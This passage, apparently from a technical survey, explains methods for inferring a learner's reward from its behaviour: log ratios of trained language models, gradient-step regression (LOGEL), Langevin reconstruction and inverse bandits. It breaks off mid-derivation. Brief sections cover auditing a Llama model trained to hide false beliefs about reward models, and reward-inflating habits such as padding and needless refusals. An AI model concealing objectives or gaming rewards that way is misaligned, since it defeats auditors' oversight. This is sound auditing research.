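Testing this requires a model whose training reward is known. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B with each of five published reward models, then tried to reconstruct the reward from the outputs. Their method needs only samples, not probabilities. They train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed with four from the original model. With enough data, the best score for this task is the log ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

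The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs. That is impressive for an observer who never sees a reward, though they still disagreed on about one pair in seven. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the original model on the reconstructed reward, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the result to the first trained model 46% to 49% of the time. This near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because training on a perfect log ratio would reproduce the trained model whatever the original reward was. The experiment therefore tests how well they estimated the ratio, not whether the ratio matches the original reward. They acknowledge that they don't need the exact training reward, because they aim to find habits that inflate models' scores, such as padding and needless refusals.

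In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used RLHF to make two small Pythia models less toxic, then fitted a reward for each that scores non-toxic outputs from after training above toxic ones from before. The fitted rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But sorting the outputs by toxicity requires knowing what the training was for, so an auditor looking for an unknown objective couldn't do it. The fitted rewards were also slightly more accurate than the reward model used in training, so accuracy at this task can't show that the two are the same.

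Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data and found eight that classified about equally well but assigned very different values. Some mainly punished toxicity, while others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it also means the method has not identified the training reward. Two follow-ups try to narrow the choice. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs that the extracted reward gets wrong or can barely separate. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards and checks that it narrows as evidence accumulates.

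Training with automatically checked answers would allow a sharper test. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the identity holds exactly, all correct answers to a prompt must have the same log ratio, however differently they are written. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the average log ratio of verified answers during this kind of training, but an average can't show whether the individual values are equal.

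Other work compares pairs of models to find what training changed, without trying to recover a reward. Raw log ratios can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues multiply each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. To test this score, they trained Gemma to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words related to authority, and all ten ranked highest. The training only imitated example answers, so there was no reward to recover. The weighted score also differs from the reward in the identity because it favours common words.

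In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the model before and after training on ordinary web text and count which tokens training boosts most often, even where they are irrelevant. They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that recipes score higher with chocolate in them. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked even higher, and it came from the belief that reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code. An auditor who saw only the token would know the topic, but not which feature mattered or whether it raised or lowered the score.

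## Recovering a reward from a learner that follows a gradient

The log ratio of two language models gives the right reward only if training has reached its optimum. An observer who knows how each small step of training depends on the reward can infer the reward before then. LOGEL (Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner), published by Ramponi and colleagues in 2020, does this for learners that follow the gradient of their expected return. Many popular reinforcement learning algorithms follow this gradient at least roughly, and Ramponi and colleagues cite some evidence that people learn in a similar way. Even a step that overshoots and leaves the learner worse off is informative, because its direction depends on the reward.

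### From a step to a reward

Let θ be the list of d numbers that determine Alice's policy. LOGEL takes the reward to be a weighted sum of q known features,

r(s,a) = ω · φ(s,a)

where φ(s,a) might record whether a move captures a piece or holds the centre, and ω contains the weights that Bob has to find. Let ψ(θ) be the vector of expected discounted totals of these features under Alice's policy. Her expected return is then ω · ψ(θ), and its gradient is ∇ψ(θ)ω. The matrix ∇ψ has d rows and q columns, and each entry gives the effect of one parameter on one feature total. A learning step changes her parameters by

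Δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜ ∇ψₜ ω

where αₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (It has nothing to do with the entropy scale α in soft policy improvement.)

Bob can estimate ∇ψ from recorded games without knowing the dynamics, because

∇ψ(θ) = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) Σⱼ ∇ ln π(aⱼ|sⱼ) ]

where j runs over the moves up to and including move i. This is the usual policy-gradient formula with features in place of rewards.

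Suppose Alice faces a single choice among capturing a piece, holding the centre and passing. A capture is worth 1 to her, the centre 2 and a pass 0. Her policy has one score per move and converts the scores to probabilities with a Boltzmann rule, and all three scores start out equal. A gradient step changes each score in proportion to the move's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.3 the score for capturing stays where it is, the score for the centre rises by 0.1 and the score for passing falls by 0.1. Bob doesn't know the weights ω₁ (captures) and ω₂ (centre), but he has three equations for them:

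0.3 × (2ω₁ − ω₂)/9 = 0

0.3 × (2ω₂ − ω₁)/9 = 0.1

0.3 × (−ω₁ − ω₂)/9 = −0.1

The only solution is ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 2, so a single step is enough.

Real data are noisy and the equations conflict. LOGEL therefore picks the weights that minimise the total squared error

Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜ∇ψₜω‖²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to ω is zero, so Σₜ αₜ∇ψₜᵀ(Δₜ − αₜ∇ψₜω) = 0. Solving for ω gives

ω̂ = ( Σₜ αₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ )⁻¹ ( Σₜ αₜ ∇ψₜᵀΔₜ )

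This is ordinary linear regression, with the learner's steps as the data.

The inverse exists only if the matrix in the first bracket has full rank, which means that every change to the weights must alter at least one predicted step. In the example, Bob assumed that passing is worth nothing. If he gives passing its own weight, the condition fails, because adding the same number to all three weights doesn't affect any step. More generally, the condition fails whenever some combination of the features amounts to reward shaping, because the shaping terms add up to f(s₀) under every policy and so their gradient is zero. LOGEL can therefore return a single answer only when the chosen features rule out shaping. If the matrix is singular or nearly so, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty on the size of the weights, which selects the smallest set of weights that fits about equally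 well.

### Unknown learning rates and cloned policies

Outside simulations, Bob can't see Alice's parameters or learning rates. In principle he could search for the starting policy, learning rates and weights that make all her recorded moves most likely. But each policy depends on every gradient before it, so with m steps this requires derivatives of the return up to order m.

LOGEL splits the problem in two. It first clones each policy from its own batch of trajectories. It then alternates between two easy calculations. With the learning rates held fixed, the regression formula gives the weights. With the weights held fixed, the best rate for each step is

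αₜ = max( ε, gₜ·Δₜ / gₜ·gₜ ), where gₜ = ∇ψₜω

and ε is a small positive number. The fraction is the length of the observed step in the predicted direction, relative to the length of the prediction.

The alternating estimate can't determine the scale of the reward. If Bob doubles every learning rate and halves every weight, each product αₜω stays the same and so does the fit. In the example, weights of (1, 2) with a rate of 0.3 fit as well as (0.5, 1) with a rate of 0.6. He would still learn that the centre is worth twice as much as a capture, but the scale he gets depends on where the calculation started. This is harmless if he only wants to find the optimal policy. The learning rates need the lower limit ε because without it he could flip the sign of every weight and rate, and conclude that Alice was trying to lose.

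### How much data the observer needs

Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the weights for the case where Bob knows the parameters and rates but has to estimate ∇ψ from n trajectories per policy. With high probability the error is at most of the order of

(M/λ) √( dq ln(2/δ) / 2n ) × ( √(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq) )

where m is the number of observed steps, M limits the size of the matrices, λ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix that the regression inverts, and δ sets the probability of failure. The error falls with the square root of n, so four times as many trajectories halve it. It grows as λ shrinks, which happens when two features rise and fall together and Bob can hardly tell which one Alice cares about.

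More learning steps shrink only the first term in the last bracket. For a policy with 20 parameters and a reward with 5 features, dq = 100, and the two terms after one step are about 2.1 and 10. Even infinitely many steps would leave the 10, so the bound, taken at face value, would improve by less than a fifth.

The remaining term arises because noise in a regression's explanatory variables doesn't average out. Suppose two features have weights 1 and 0.9, and their true gradients vary independently from step to step with variance 1. If the noise in Bob's gradient estimates has variance 0.5 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, then with unlimited steps his regression converges to weights of 1/1.5 = 0.67 and 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. The weight on the noisier feature shrinks more, so he ranks the features in the wrong order. Only more trajectories per policy would fix this.

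Cloning adds further error. For a single step between two Gaussian policies, Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound that also falls with the square root of n, but becomes large if the recorded states are too similar to determine the policy.

### Grid-world tests

The first tests used a grid divided into five regions with reward weights −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learner started in the top left corner and returned there whenever it reached the region worth 0. It used G(PO)MDP, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and the observer saw its true parameters. Ramponi and colleagues normalised the weights before comparing them and averaged the results over 20 runs. Given enough trajectories, the observer recovered the weights from a single learning step. With only five trajectories of 20 moves per policy, it needed several steps, and the error kept falling as the number of steps rose from 2 to 10.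 The researchers conclude that the bias in the bound made no practical difference here.

The grid has a problem similar to the one with passing. Each cell belongs to one region, so the five region indicators always add up to 1, and raising all five weights by the same amount doesn't change the true gradient. The exact gradients therefore determine only the differences between the weights. This matters little here because the true weights add up to nearly zero. The smallest weights with the right differences are −2.6, −0.6, −4.6, 7.4 and 0.4, which are within 0.1 of the true ones after normalising.

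In the second test, the observer had to clone the learners' policies. One learner followed the plain gradient, using G(PO)MDP, and the other three used Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL found weights that led to good behaviour for all four. The 2019 method failed on the G(PO)MDP learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. Cloning alone reproduced the learner's last policy, whether that policy was good or bad. LOGEL had an advantage because it was given which cells shared a reward, so it had to estimate only five numbers.

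### Robots and a simulated car

For larger problems, Ramponi and colleagues used two of the robots from the 2019 experiments, Reacher and Hopper. The learner trained with PPO, and the observer saw updates 10 to 20. The observer then trained on the recovered reward, starting from the learner's initial policy. Over ten runs, LOGEL's reward worked on both robots, although training was slower on Reacher. The 2019 method again failed on Hopper. T-REX learns a reward from ranked trajectories, and in these experiments later trajectories were ranked higher. It succeeded on Hopper and failed on Reacher.

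LOGEL's features gave it an advantage in the comparison. On Hopper it had two: the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the action. The simulator's own reward consists of forward speed, a small penalty for large actions and a bonus for staying upright, so the experimenters had supplied most of it in the features. As the scale doesn't matter, the observer only had to find the ratio of two weights and their signs. On Reacher, LOGEL had 26 radial basis functions (overlapping bumps) of the distance to the target, plus the squared size of the action. Both rival methods had to train neural networks. LOGEL's two Hopper features also can't express a reward for falling, which is the suspected cause of the 2019 method's failure there. The experiment shows that an observer can use gradient steps to set the weights of a well-chosen reward, but not which assumption about the learner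 is better, because the rewards differed as well.

A preliminary test on a simulated car shows how the weights can go wrong. The car had to join a road with higher priority and learned a set of driving rules over ten updates. Its policy wasn't differentiable, so LOGEL approximated it with a linear one. The weights below are normalised to add up to 1.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
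| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

The true reward weights crashes nearly 590 times as heavily as time, while the recovered reward weights them only 24 times as heavily. A car trained on the recovered reward would therefore accept about 25 times as much risk of a crash to save the same amount of time. Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar, which is true only of how they look on a bar chart. The regression bias could be partly responsible for the difference, since crashes are presumably rare and their gradient hard to estimate, but the linear approximation to the policy could also contribute.

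### When every game comes from a different policy

LOGEL needs a batch of trajectories from each policy, which Bob doesn't have if Alice changes her policy between moves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by pooling games that are close together in time. It also replaces the weighted features with a neural network, since good features are hard to choose.

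They assume that the learner uses a form of REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms, and updates its parameters after each move by

αγᵗ r(sₜ₊₁) ∇ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

A move that leads to a positive reward becomes more likely, and one that leads to a negative reward becomes less likely. The observer sees every state and action but no parameters, and knows that the learning rate α is small. (REINFORCE normally multiplies by the whole return that follows a move. Applied to such a learner, this formula would tend to give the observer something closer to the value of a state than its reward.)

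In this method, called bundle behaviour cloning, the observer divides the trajectories into bundles of B consecutive games and treats each bundle as if a single policy had played it. For each bundle, the observer counts how often the learner took each action in each state and trains a network, the clone, to reproduce these frequencies. Each clone starts from the weights of the previous one. The observer then trains a second network, the reward estimate, so that the update formula produces the change in weights from one clone to the next.

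Using a clone's weights in this way is risky because very different weights can produce the same policy, so two clones may differ for reasons unrelated to learning. Starting each clone from the previous one helps. Sivakumar and colleagues also use only the last layer of weights, which they expect to vary less for irrelevant reasons. Their loss compares the push from a single move with the whole change between two bundles, so the scale of the estimate means little, and they normalise the estimate before comparing it with the true reward. For the same reason, having a small learning rate probably matters more than the observer knowing its exact value.

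The bundle size involves a trade-off. If consecutive policies never differ by more than ε in any state, in total variation distance, then with high probability the average squared error of the cloned policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where T is the number of moves per game and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Larger bundles provide more data, which shrinks the middle term, but they also mix policies that are further apart. The bound shows the trade-off but is far too loose to choose B. At the experiment's settings of γ = 0.999 and B = 15, the first term alone is about 56,000ε. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says nothing unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002.

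In the experiment, the agent crossed a 7 × 7 grid from the top left to the bottom right, moving right, left or down. The goal was worth 20, and the other squares were worth between −5 and −2. The learner played 5,000 games of 15 moves, which made 333 bundles. Sivakumar and colleagues then trained a new policy on each recovered reward and scored that policy on the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Network used for cloning | Average true reward |
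|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | 57.5 ± 4.2 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 16 hidden units (same as the learner) | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 8 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 24 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 32 hidden units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| Recovered | 3 layers, 16 hidden units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
| Recovered | 5 layers, 16 hidden units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

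With a suitable network, the recovered reward was as good for training as the true one. The observer doesn't need to know the learner's exact architecture but must still take it into account. There is no obvious reason why 24 hidden units should work and 32 should not, and an observer without access to the true reward couldn't tell which network had worked. The recovered rewards were most reliable along the routes the learner used. Over ten training runs, the estimates varied most in the bottom left corner, where the learner seldom went.

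Sivakumar and colleagues also found that the observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from just the first 50 bundles, or 750 games. They did not run LOGEL or the 2019 method on the same data, so the benefit of bundling over cloning smaller batches remains untested outside the theory.

### Recovering the whole objective

Vikram Krishnamurthy of Cornell University and several co-authors study gradient learners from a signal-processing perspective. One of their examples is an adversary's radar that adapts to its targets. The observer can watch the radar's settings change but can't choose which ones it tries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents their method, which Krishnamurthy and George Yin introduced in 2021.

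The observer sees only the sequence of parameters θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … and obtains a noisy gradient from each difference, without needing states, actions, features or dynamics. It recovers the learner's whole objective J(θ), the expected return of every possible setting of the parameters, rather than the reward function. In Alice's case, Bob would learn how well any policy does against her grandfather, including policies she never tried. He wouldn't learn why, because J mixes the reward with the dynamics, and he would have to start again if a house rule changed.

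A learner that climbs to the nearest peak and stays there reveals little about the rest of the landscape. The method therefore assumes many learners that start from random points, or one learner that keeps restarting. The observer knows the density π₀ of the starting points.

The observer reconstructs the landscape with Langevin dynamics, a way of drawing random samples by combining uphill steps with noise. It moves a point x of its own according to

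xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (μβ/2) ∇J(xₖ) + √μ nₖ

where μ is a small step size, β sets the strength of the uphill pull, and nₖ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pushes the point towards peaks and the noise scatters it. In one dimension, the two effects balance when the density p of visits satisfies pβJ' = p', which is the same as (ln p)' = βJ'. In the long run, then, p(x) is proportional to exp(βJ(x)), and the observer can read J from the logarithm of the density, up to a constant. If β = 1 and the point spends 7.4 times as long near one setting as near another, the first has an expected return about 2 higher.

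The formula requires the gradient at x, but the observer only has gradients at the points θₖ where the learners are. A kernel solves this by giving each observed gradient a weight that shrinks with its distance from x, for instance following a Gaussian of width h, so that distant gradients have almost no effect.

Weighting introduces a distortion, because regions with many learners supply more gradients and so pull harder. As h shrinks, the average pull at x approaches π₀(x)∇J(x) instead of ∇J(x). One version of the algorithm simply divides by π₀:

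xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (μβ/2) K_h(θₖ − xₖ) gₖ / π₀(xₖ) + √μ nₖ

where gₖ is the observed gradient and K_h the kernel. Krishnamurthy's main version avoids the division. It scales both the pull and the noise by π₀ and adds a correction term, so that the point moves slowly where learners rarely start but still has the same long-run density. Both versions treat the observed points as though they were spread like the starting points, which is most plausible if the learners restart often.

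The scale of J remains unknown, as it does in LOGEL, because doubling the learner's step size has the same effect on its updates as doubling J.

In Krishnamurthy's first example, 100,000 learners took 100 steps each on a landscape with two parameters and two peaks. For each parameter separately, he compared samples from his method, which relied on the learners' gradients, with samples from ordinary Langevin dynamics, which could use the gradient at any point. The variational distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap, was 0.012 for one parameter and 0.020 for the other. Relying on other agents' gradients therefore reduced accuracy very little, but the method needed ten million gradients to map two parameters.

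A second example involved reinforcement learning proper, in a decision process with two states, two actions and a limit on an average cost. The learners followed policy gradients with a heavy penalty for departing from the limit. Without knowing the transition probabilities, the observer produced samples that traced the curved ridge of policies that just met the limit. The samples contained little information about other policies, as expected, because the method samples in proportion to exp(βJ). It rarely visits regions where J is low, so its estimates of J there are unreliable.

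### The cost of waiting for a nearby gradient

Widening the kernel uses more of the observations but makes the gradients less accurate, because it smooths out detail in the landscape. The problem quickly worsens as the number of parameters grows. If a learner is within the kernel's range on any one parameter a tenth of the time, independently of the others, it is within range on two parameters 1% of the time and on ten parameters once in ten billion steps.

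Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, worked out how far the samples can be from the right distribution after k steps. They measure this with the 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the samples to correct them. With a suitably narrow kernel, the distance is at most of the order of

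kμ√μ + exp(−kμ)

The first term comes from taking discrete steps, and it accumulates over a longer run unless the steps are smaller. The second is the lingering influence of the starting point, which a longer run removes. For a precision setting of 0.01, the formulas require a step size below 0.000005, and the number of steps must be about a million times β times a constant that describes how hard the landscape is to explore. The upper limit given for this constant grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The required kernel width also shrinks exponentially for common kernels such as the Gaussian.

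The bound also depends on how the learner behaves. Its gradients must not become too small, so Snow and Krishnamurthy restart the learner whenever its gradient falls below a threshold. The guarantee becomes useless as that threshold approaches zero. The learner must also move around enough to reveal the reward landscape, but not so far that it rarely comes near the observer's point. Someone who steadily gets better at one task and then stops practising doesn't fit these conditions well. A group of learners starting from different places fits better, and the method can process their records one after another.

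For larger problems, Krishnamurthy's version collects a pool of observed gradients before each move and averages them, giving the most weight to those nearest x. The weights always add up to 1, so x can move even when no learner is close, and the observer no longer needs to know π₀. But if no learner in the pool is near x, the average reflects gradients at other points. Snow and Krishnamurthy's guarantee does not cover this version.

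### Replacing the kernel

Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026), in *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the kernel. They write the gradient at x as the average gradient over trajectories that pass exactly through x at a chosen time. A recorded trajectory has zero probability of doing this because its position is a continuous random variable, so the kernel method uses trajectories that pass near x instead. Malliavin calculus, which describes how a random quantity responds to small changes in the noise that produced it, provides an exact formula that uses trajectories further from x.

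The idea is easiest to see with a single standard normal variable X. Its density at a point a is equal to

p(a) = E[ 1{X > a} X ]

where 1{X > a} is 1 if X exceeds a and 0 otherwise. At a = 0, for instance, both sides are 0.399. A kernel estimate of the density would use only draws close to a, but this one uses every draw above it. In the same way, for a smooth function g,

g(a)p(a) = E[ 1{X > a} ( X g(X) − g'(X) ) ]

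and dividing the second formula by the first gives g(a). In the full method, X becomes the learner's position at the chosen time and g the gradient of its loss (the objective with its sign reversed). A more complicated weight, calculated from the learner's whole path, takes the place of the factor X.

The error now shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, as in an ordinary average, and there is no kernel width to choose. Kernel estimates improve more slowly because the window has to narrow as the data accumulate. However, the new formula also requires the observer to have g', the second derivative of the loss, and the learner must follow Langevin dynamics, adding random noise to its own gradient steps.

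Krishnamurthy and Snow tested the method on the loss x⁴/4 + x²/2, which has a single minimum. With 5,000 simulated trajectories, the estimated gradient was close to the true one between −1 and 1, with a slight bias that they attribute to dividing one estimate by another. They then ran the observer's own chain for 2,000 steps and discarded the first 300. The gradient estimates were occasionally far off, but the reconstructed loss agreed closely with the true one, up to an additive constant.

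This confirms that the formula works, but on a problem that could be solved without it. The simulated observer sees the exact gradient at every point the learner visits, and with one parameter it could recover the loss by plotting those gradients in order and adding them up. That shortcut breaks down with noisy gradients and many parameters, where there are too many points to fill in. Krishnamurthy and Snow say that the formulas extend to several dimensions, but their experiment has only one, so it is still unclear whether the method avoids the problem that limits the kernel.

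## Recovering rewards from exploration in bandit problems

The gradient methods need many trajectories, but in a bandit problem, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown average rewards, a single run of choices can be enough. An expert would pull the best arm every time, so an observer would learn only that the others are worse. A learner has to try them all, and a sensible one gives up on a terrible arm sooner than on one that is nearly the best. The number of times it pulls an inferior arm therefore measures how much worse that arm is than the best one.

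### Reading a gap from one run

Suppose Alice can play two slot machines 10,000 times in total, and each play pays between 0 and 1. She uses the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, a standard bandit algorithm, which scores each machine by

average payout so far + √(2 ln T / N)

where T is the total number of plays, here 10,000, and N is the number of times she has played that machine. She always plays the machine with the higher score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so a machine that she has hardly tried gets the benefit of the doubt.

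As Alice settles on the better machine, its bonus shrinks towards zero. She returns to the worse machine only when its bonus is large enough to make up the difference between the averages, and each return makes that bonus smaller. If the true averages differ by Δ, it takes roughly 2 ln T / Δ² plays of the worse machine to bring its bonus down to Δ, so halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of plays.

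Suppose Bob has counted 9,000 plays of the better machine and 184 of the worse one. Their bonuses are about 0.05 and 0.32. Alice plays the worse machine once more and then goes back to the better one. When she chose the worse machine, its score must have been at least as high, so the better machine's average was ahead by no more than the difference in bonuses, about 0.27. When she went back, the lead must have been at least as large as the new difference, which is also about 0.27 because one more play reduces the bonus by less than 0.001. One payout can move an average over 185 plays by at most 1/185. Bob therefore knows the gap between Alice's two averages to within about 0.006 without seeing any payouts.

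However, Alice's averages are only estimates of the true ones. If the worse machine pays 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, her average for it after 184 plays has a standard error of about 0.04. Nearly all of Bob's uncertainty about the true gap comes from this error.

### The inverse bandit problem

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal et al., 2022) calls this the inverse bandit problem, which is to estimate every arm's average reward from one run of a learner's choices. The observer only watches, unlike the assistive robot in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019). For UCB learners, Guo et al. apply Bob's calculation at the learner's last switch from the inferior arm to the one it pulls most.

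Their other estimator is for successive arm elimination. This learner pulls all the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average is more than twice the bonus below the leader's. The remaining arms always have the same number of pulls and the same bonus, so the estimated gap is twice the bonus at the dropped arm's last pull. If a learner with 10,000 pulls drops an arm after trying it 1,000 times, the bonus is 0.136 and the estimated gap is again about 0.27. This learner uses more than five times as many pulls on the inferior arm as Alice did, but the estimate is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.02.

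No observer can avoid this trade-off. If E[n] is the expected number of times that the learner pulls an inferior arm, the expected error in that arm's estimated reward is at least

(1/16) × min( 1/√E[n], 1 )

in at least one of two similar bandit problems. Guo and colleagues prove this for rewards of 0 or 1 with averages between ¼ and ¾, and it holds even if the observer knows the learner's rule and the best arm's average. The learner itself has only n noisy samples of the arm's reward, and an observer who can't see the samples can't do better.

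Both estimators come close to this limit. Their expected error is at most of the order of

√( ln(E[n]√K) / E[n] )

where K is the number of arms. The guarantee requires a run long enough for the best arm to get the most pulls. For two arms that are 0.27 apart, 10,000 pulls are enough.

With two arms, the limit depends on the learner's regret, the total reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm. Each pull of the inferior arm loses Δ, so the regret is Δ times the number of such pulls, and the observer's error is about √(Δ/regret). Cutting the regret to a quarter doubles the error. The most efficient learners pull the inferior arm only about ln T/Δ² times in T pulls, so more data hardly helps. Increasing T from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles ln T, which reduces the error by less than a third.

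To study less efficient learners, Guo and colleagues replace ln T in the bonus with (Tᵖ − 1)/p, where p is between 0 and 1. Regret then grows like Tᵖ. At T = 10,000 and p = 0.25, the new term is 36 instead of 9.2, so the learner pulls inferior arms about four times as often. In their simulations, the observer's errors were smaller for p = 0.25 than for p = 0.15, and when they plotted squared error against regret, the results for both learners fell on the same line. In a test with four arms, the observer made larger errors on the worse arms because the learner had pulled them less often.

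Exploration helps the observer only if it depends on the rewards. An explore-then-commit learner pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the one that did best. Its regret per pull goes to zero, but its choices reveal only which arm did best. An observer who knows only that the learner has low regret therefore can't count on recovering how far apart the arms' mean rewards are.

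An observer who knows only that an arm's number of pulls n is proportional to ln T/Δ² could estimate its gap Δ as C₀√(ln T/n), but the right constant C₀ depends on the learner's rule and can differ between arms. Guo and colleagues show that the resulting error doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. If the observer knows the form of the bonus but not its size, all the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor, so their ratios are still correct. To turn gaps into rewards, the observer also needs the best arm's average reward.

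Guo and colleagues also tried the UCB estimator on battery charging, where the arms are charging protocols and the reward is the battery's lifetime. They simulated the learners with lifetimes based on real experiments, and the estimates for 20 protocols improved as the runs got longer. They suggest that an observer could use the method to assess old experiments without repeating them, but a laboratory that recorded its choices would normally have recorded the results too.

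### Arms with features in common

Alice learns nothing about one slot machine by playing the other. But films share genres and actors, so a learner that recommends one film also learns about similar ones. The number of times it recommends a film is therefore a poor measure of that film's gap.

Guha, James and colleagues (2024) solve the inverse problem for one learner of this kind in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*. Each arm is a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The learner uses phased elimination. At the end of phase ℓ, it estimates the weights from that phase's rewards, then drops every arm whose estimated reward is more than 2ε below the highest estimate, where ε = 2^(−ℓ).

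If the learner drops an arm only in the last phase, that arm's reward must be slightly below the best. The observer picks d such arms that point in well-separated directions, assigns them all the same reward just below the best arm's, and solves for the weights by least squares. The error shrinks like T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where ω > 1 describes the shape of the set of arms around the best one. At ω = 2, halving the error takes sixteen times as many pulls. For very large ω it takes about four times as many, which matches the lower bound of order √(d/T) that Guha and colleagues prove. The estimate improves much faster than the √ln T rate for an efficient learner with separate arms, because a dense set contains many arms that are only slightly worse than the best, and the learner has to keep comparing them. The guarantee fails if the set has no suitable arms in some direction.

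Guha and colleagues compared the observer's weights with the learner's final estimate. In the table, guessing zero for every weight would give an error of 1.

| Arms | Features (d) | Observer's error | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a sphere | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Points on a sphere | 8 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Films | 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| Films | 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Music | 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
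| Music | 8 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

With eight features, the observer sometimes estimates the weights more accurately than the learner, without seeing any rewards. This can happen because the observer knows the best arm and its reward, while the learner estimates the weights using only the last phase, when the remaining arms are probably too similar to tell the weights apart. The learner doesn't need accurate weights to find a good arm. In the film and music tests, the learner was a simulated recommender and the weights were a user's tastes. With four or more features, the errors were between 0.36 and 0.50, so the observer could infer only roughly what the user liked from the recommendations.

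In a contextual bandit the options also change from round to round, as on a site that recommends new items every day. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) turns each choice by a UCB learner into inequalities requiring the chosen option's estimated reward plus its bonus to be at least as high as each alternative's. The estimates depend on rewards that the observer can't see, so *IBCB* replaces those rewards with their expected values under the unknown weights. Every inequality is then linear in the weights, and a standard optimisation finds the smallest weights that satisfy them all. This is an approximation, because some choices result from lucky or unlucky rewards, and the true weights may violate the inequalities for those choices.

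In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) instead discard the exploration. They drop the first T^0.9 of T choices, about 4,000 out of 10,000, and look for weights that reproduce as many of the remaining choices as possible. If the learner is right more than half the time by then, the average reward lost by following the recovered rule shrinks roughly like 1/√T, as fast as the learner's own average regret. In simulations with 200 options and 50 features, imitating all the choices gave less accurate weights than the learner's, while discarding whichever share of early choices worked best gave weights about as accurate as the learner's.

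Discarding the exploration works here because each new set of options is a new comparison, so even an expert's choices gradually reveal the relative weights of the features, though not their overall scale. Xu and colleagues can estimate the scale because they know the size of the exploration bonus and can compare the rewards with it. Alice always has the same two slot machines to choose from, so without her exploration Bob would know only which machine is better.

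### Recovering what the learner believes

Bob could work out Alice's averages so precisely because the UCB rule is deterministic. People often choose with some randomness, so a single switch proves nothing about their averages. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners with this kind of randomness and tries to recover the learner's own estimates of the gaps instead of the true gaps.

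The best-known example is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The learner represents its beliefs about each arm's average reward as a probability distribution. It draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs with the reward it receives. The probability that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability, under its beliefs, that the arm is the best.

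For two arms with independent normal distributions, this probability is Φ(Δ/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)). Here Δ is the gap that the learner believes in, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of its beliefs, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An observer who knows the probability and the standard deviations can solve for Δ. With more arms there is no such simple formula, so Petriconi and colleagues work with a family of rules that approximate Thompson sampling:

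qₐ = v( (μₐ − κ) / σₐ )

The probability of pulling arm a is qₐ, the learner's estimate of its average reward is μₐ, and v is an increasing function that runs from 0 to 1. The number κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Inverting v gives

μₐ = σₐ v⁻¹(qₐ) + κ

Since κ is the same for every arm, it drops out of the differences, just as ln Z(s) does in soft policy improvement. The believed gap between arm a and the arm that the learner pulls most, marked with a star, is

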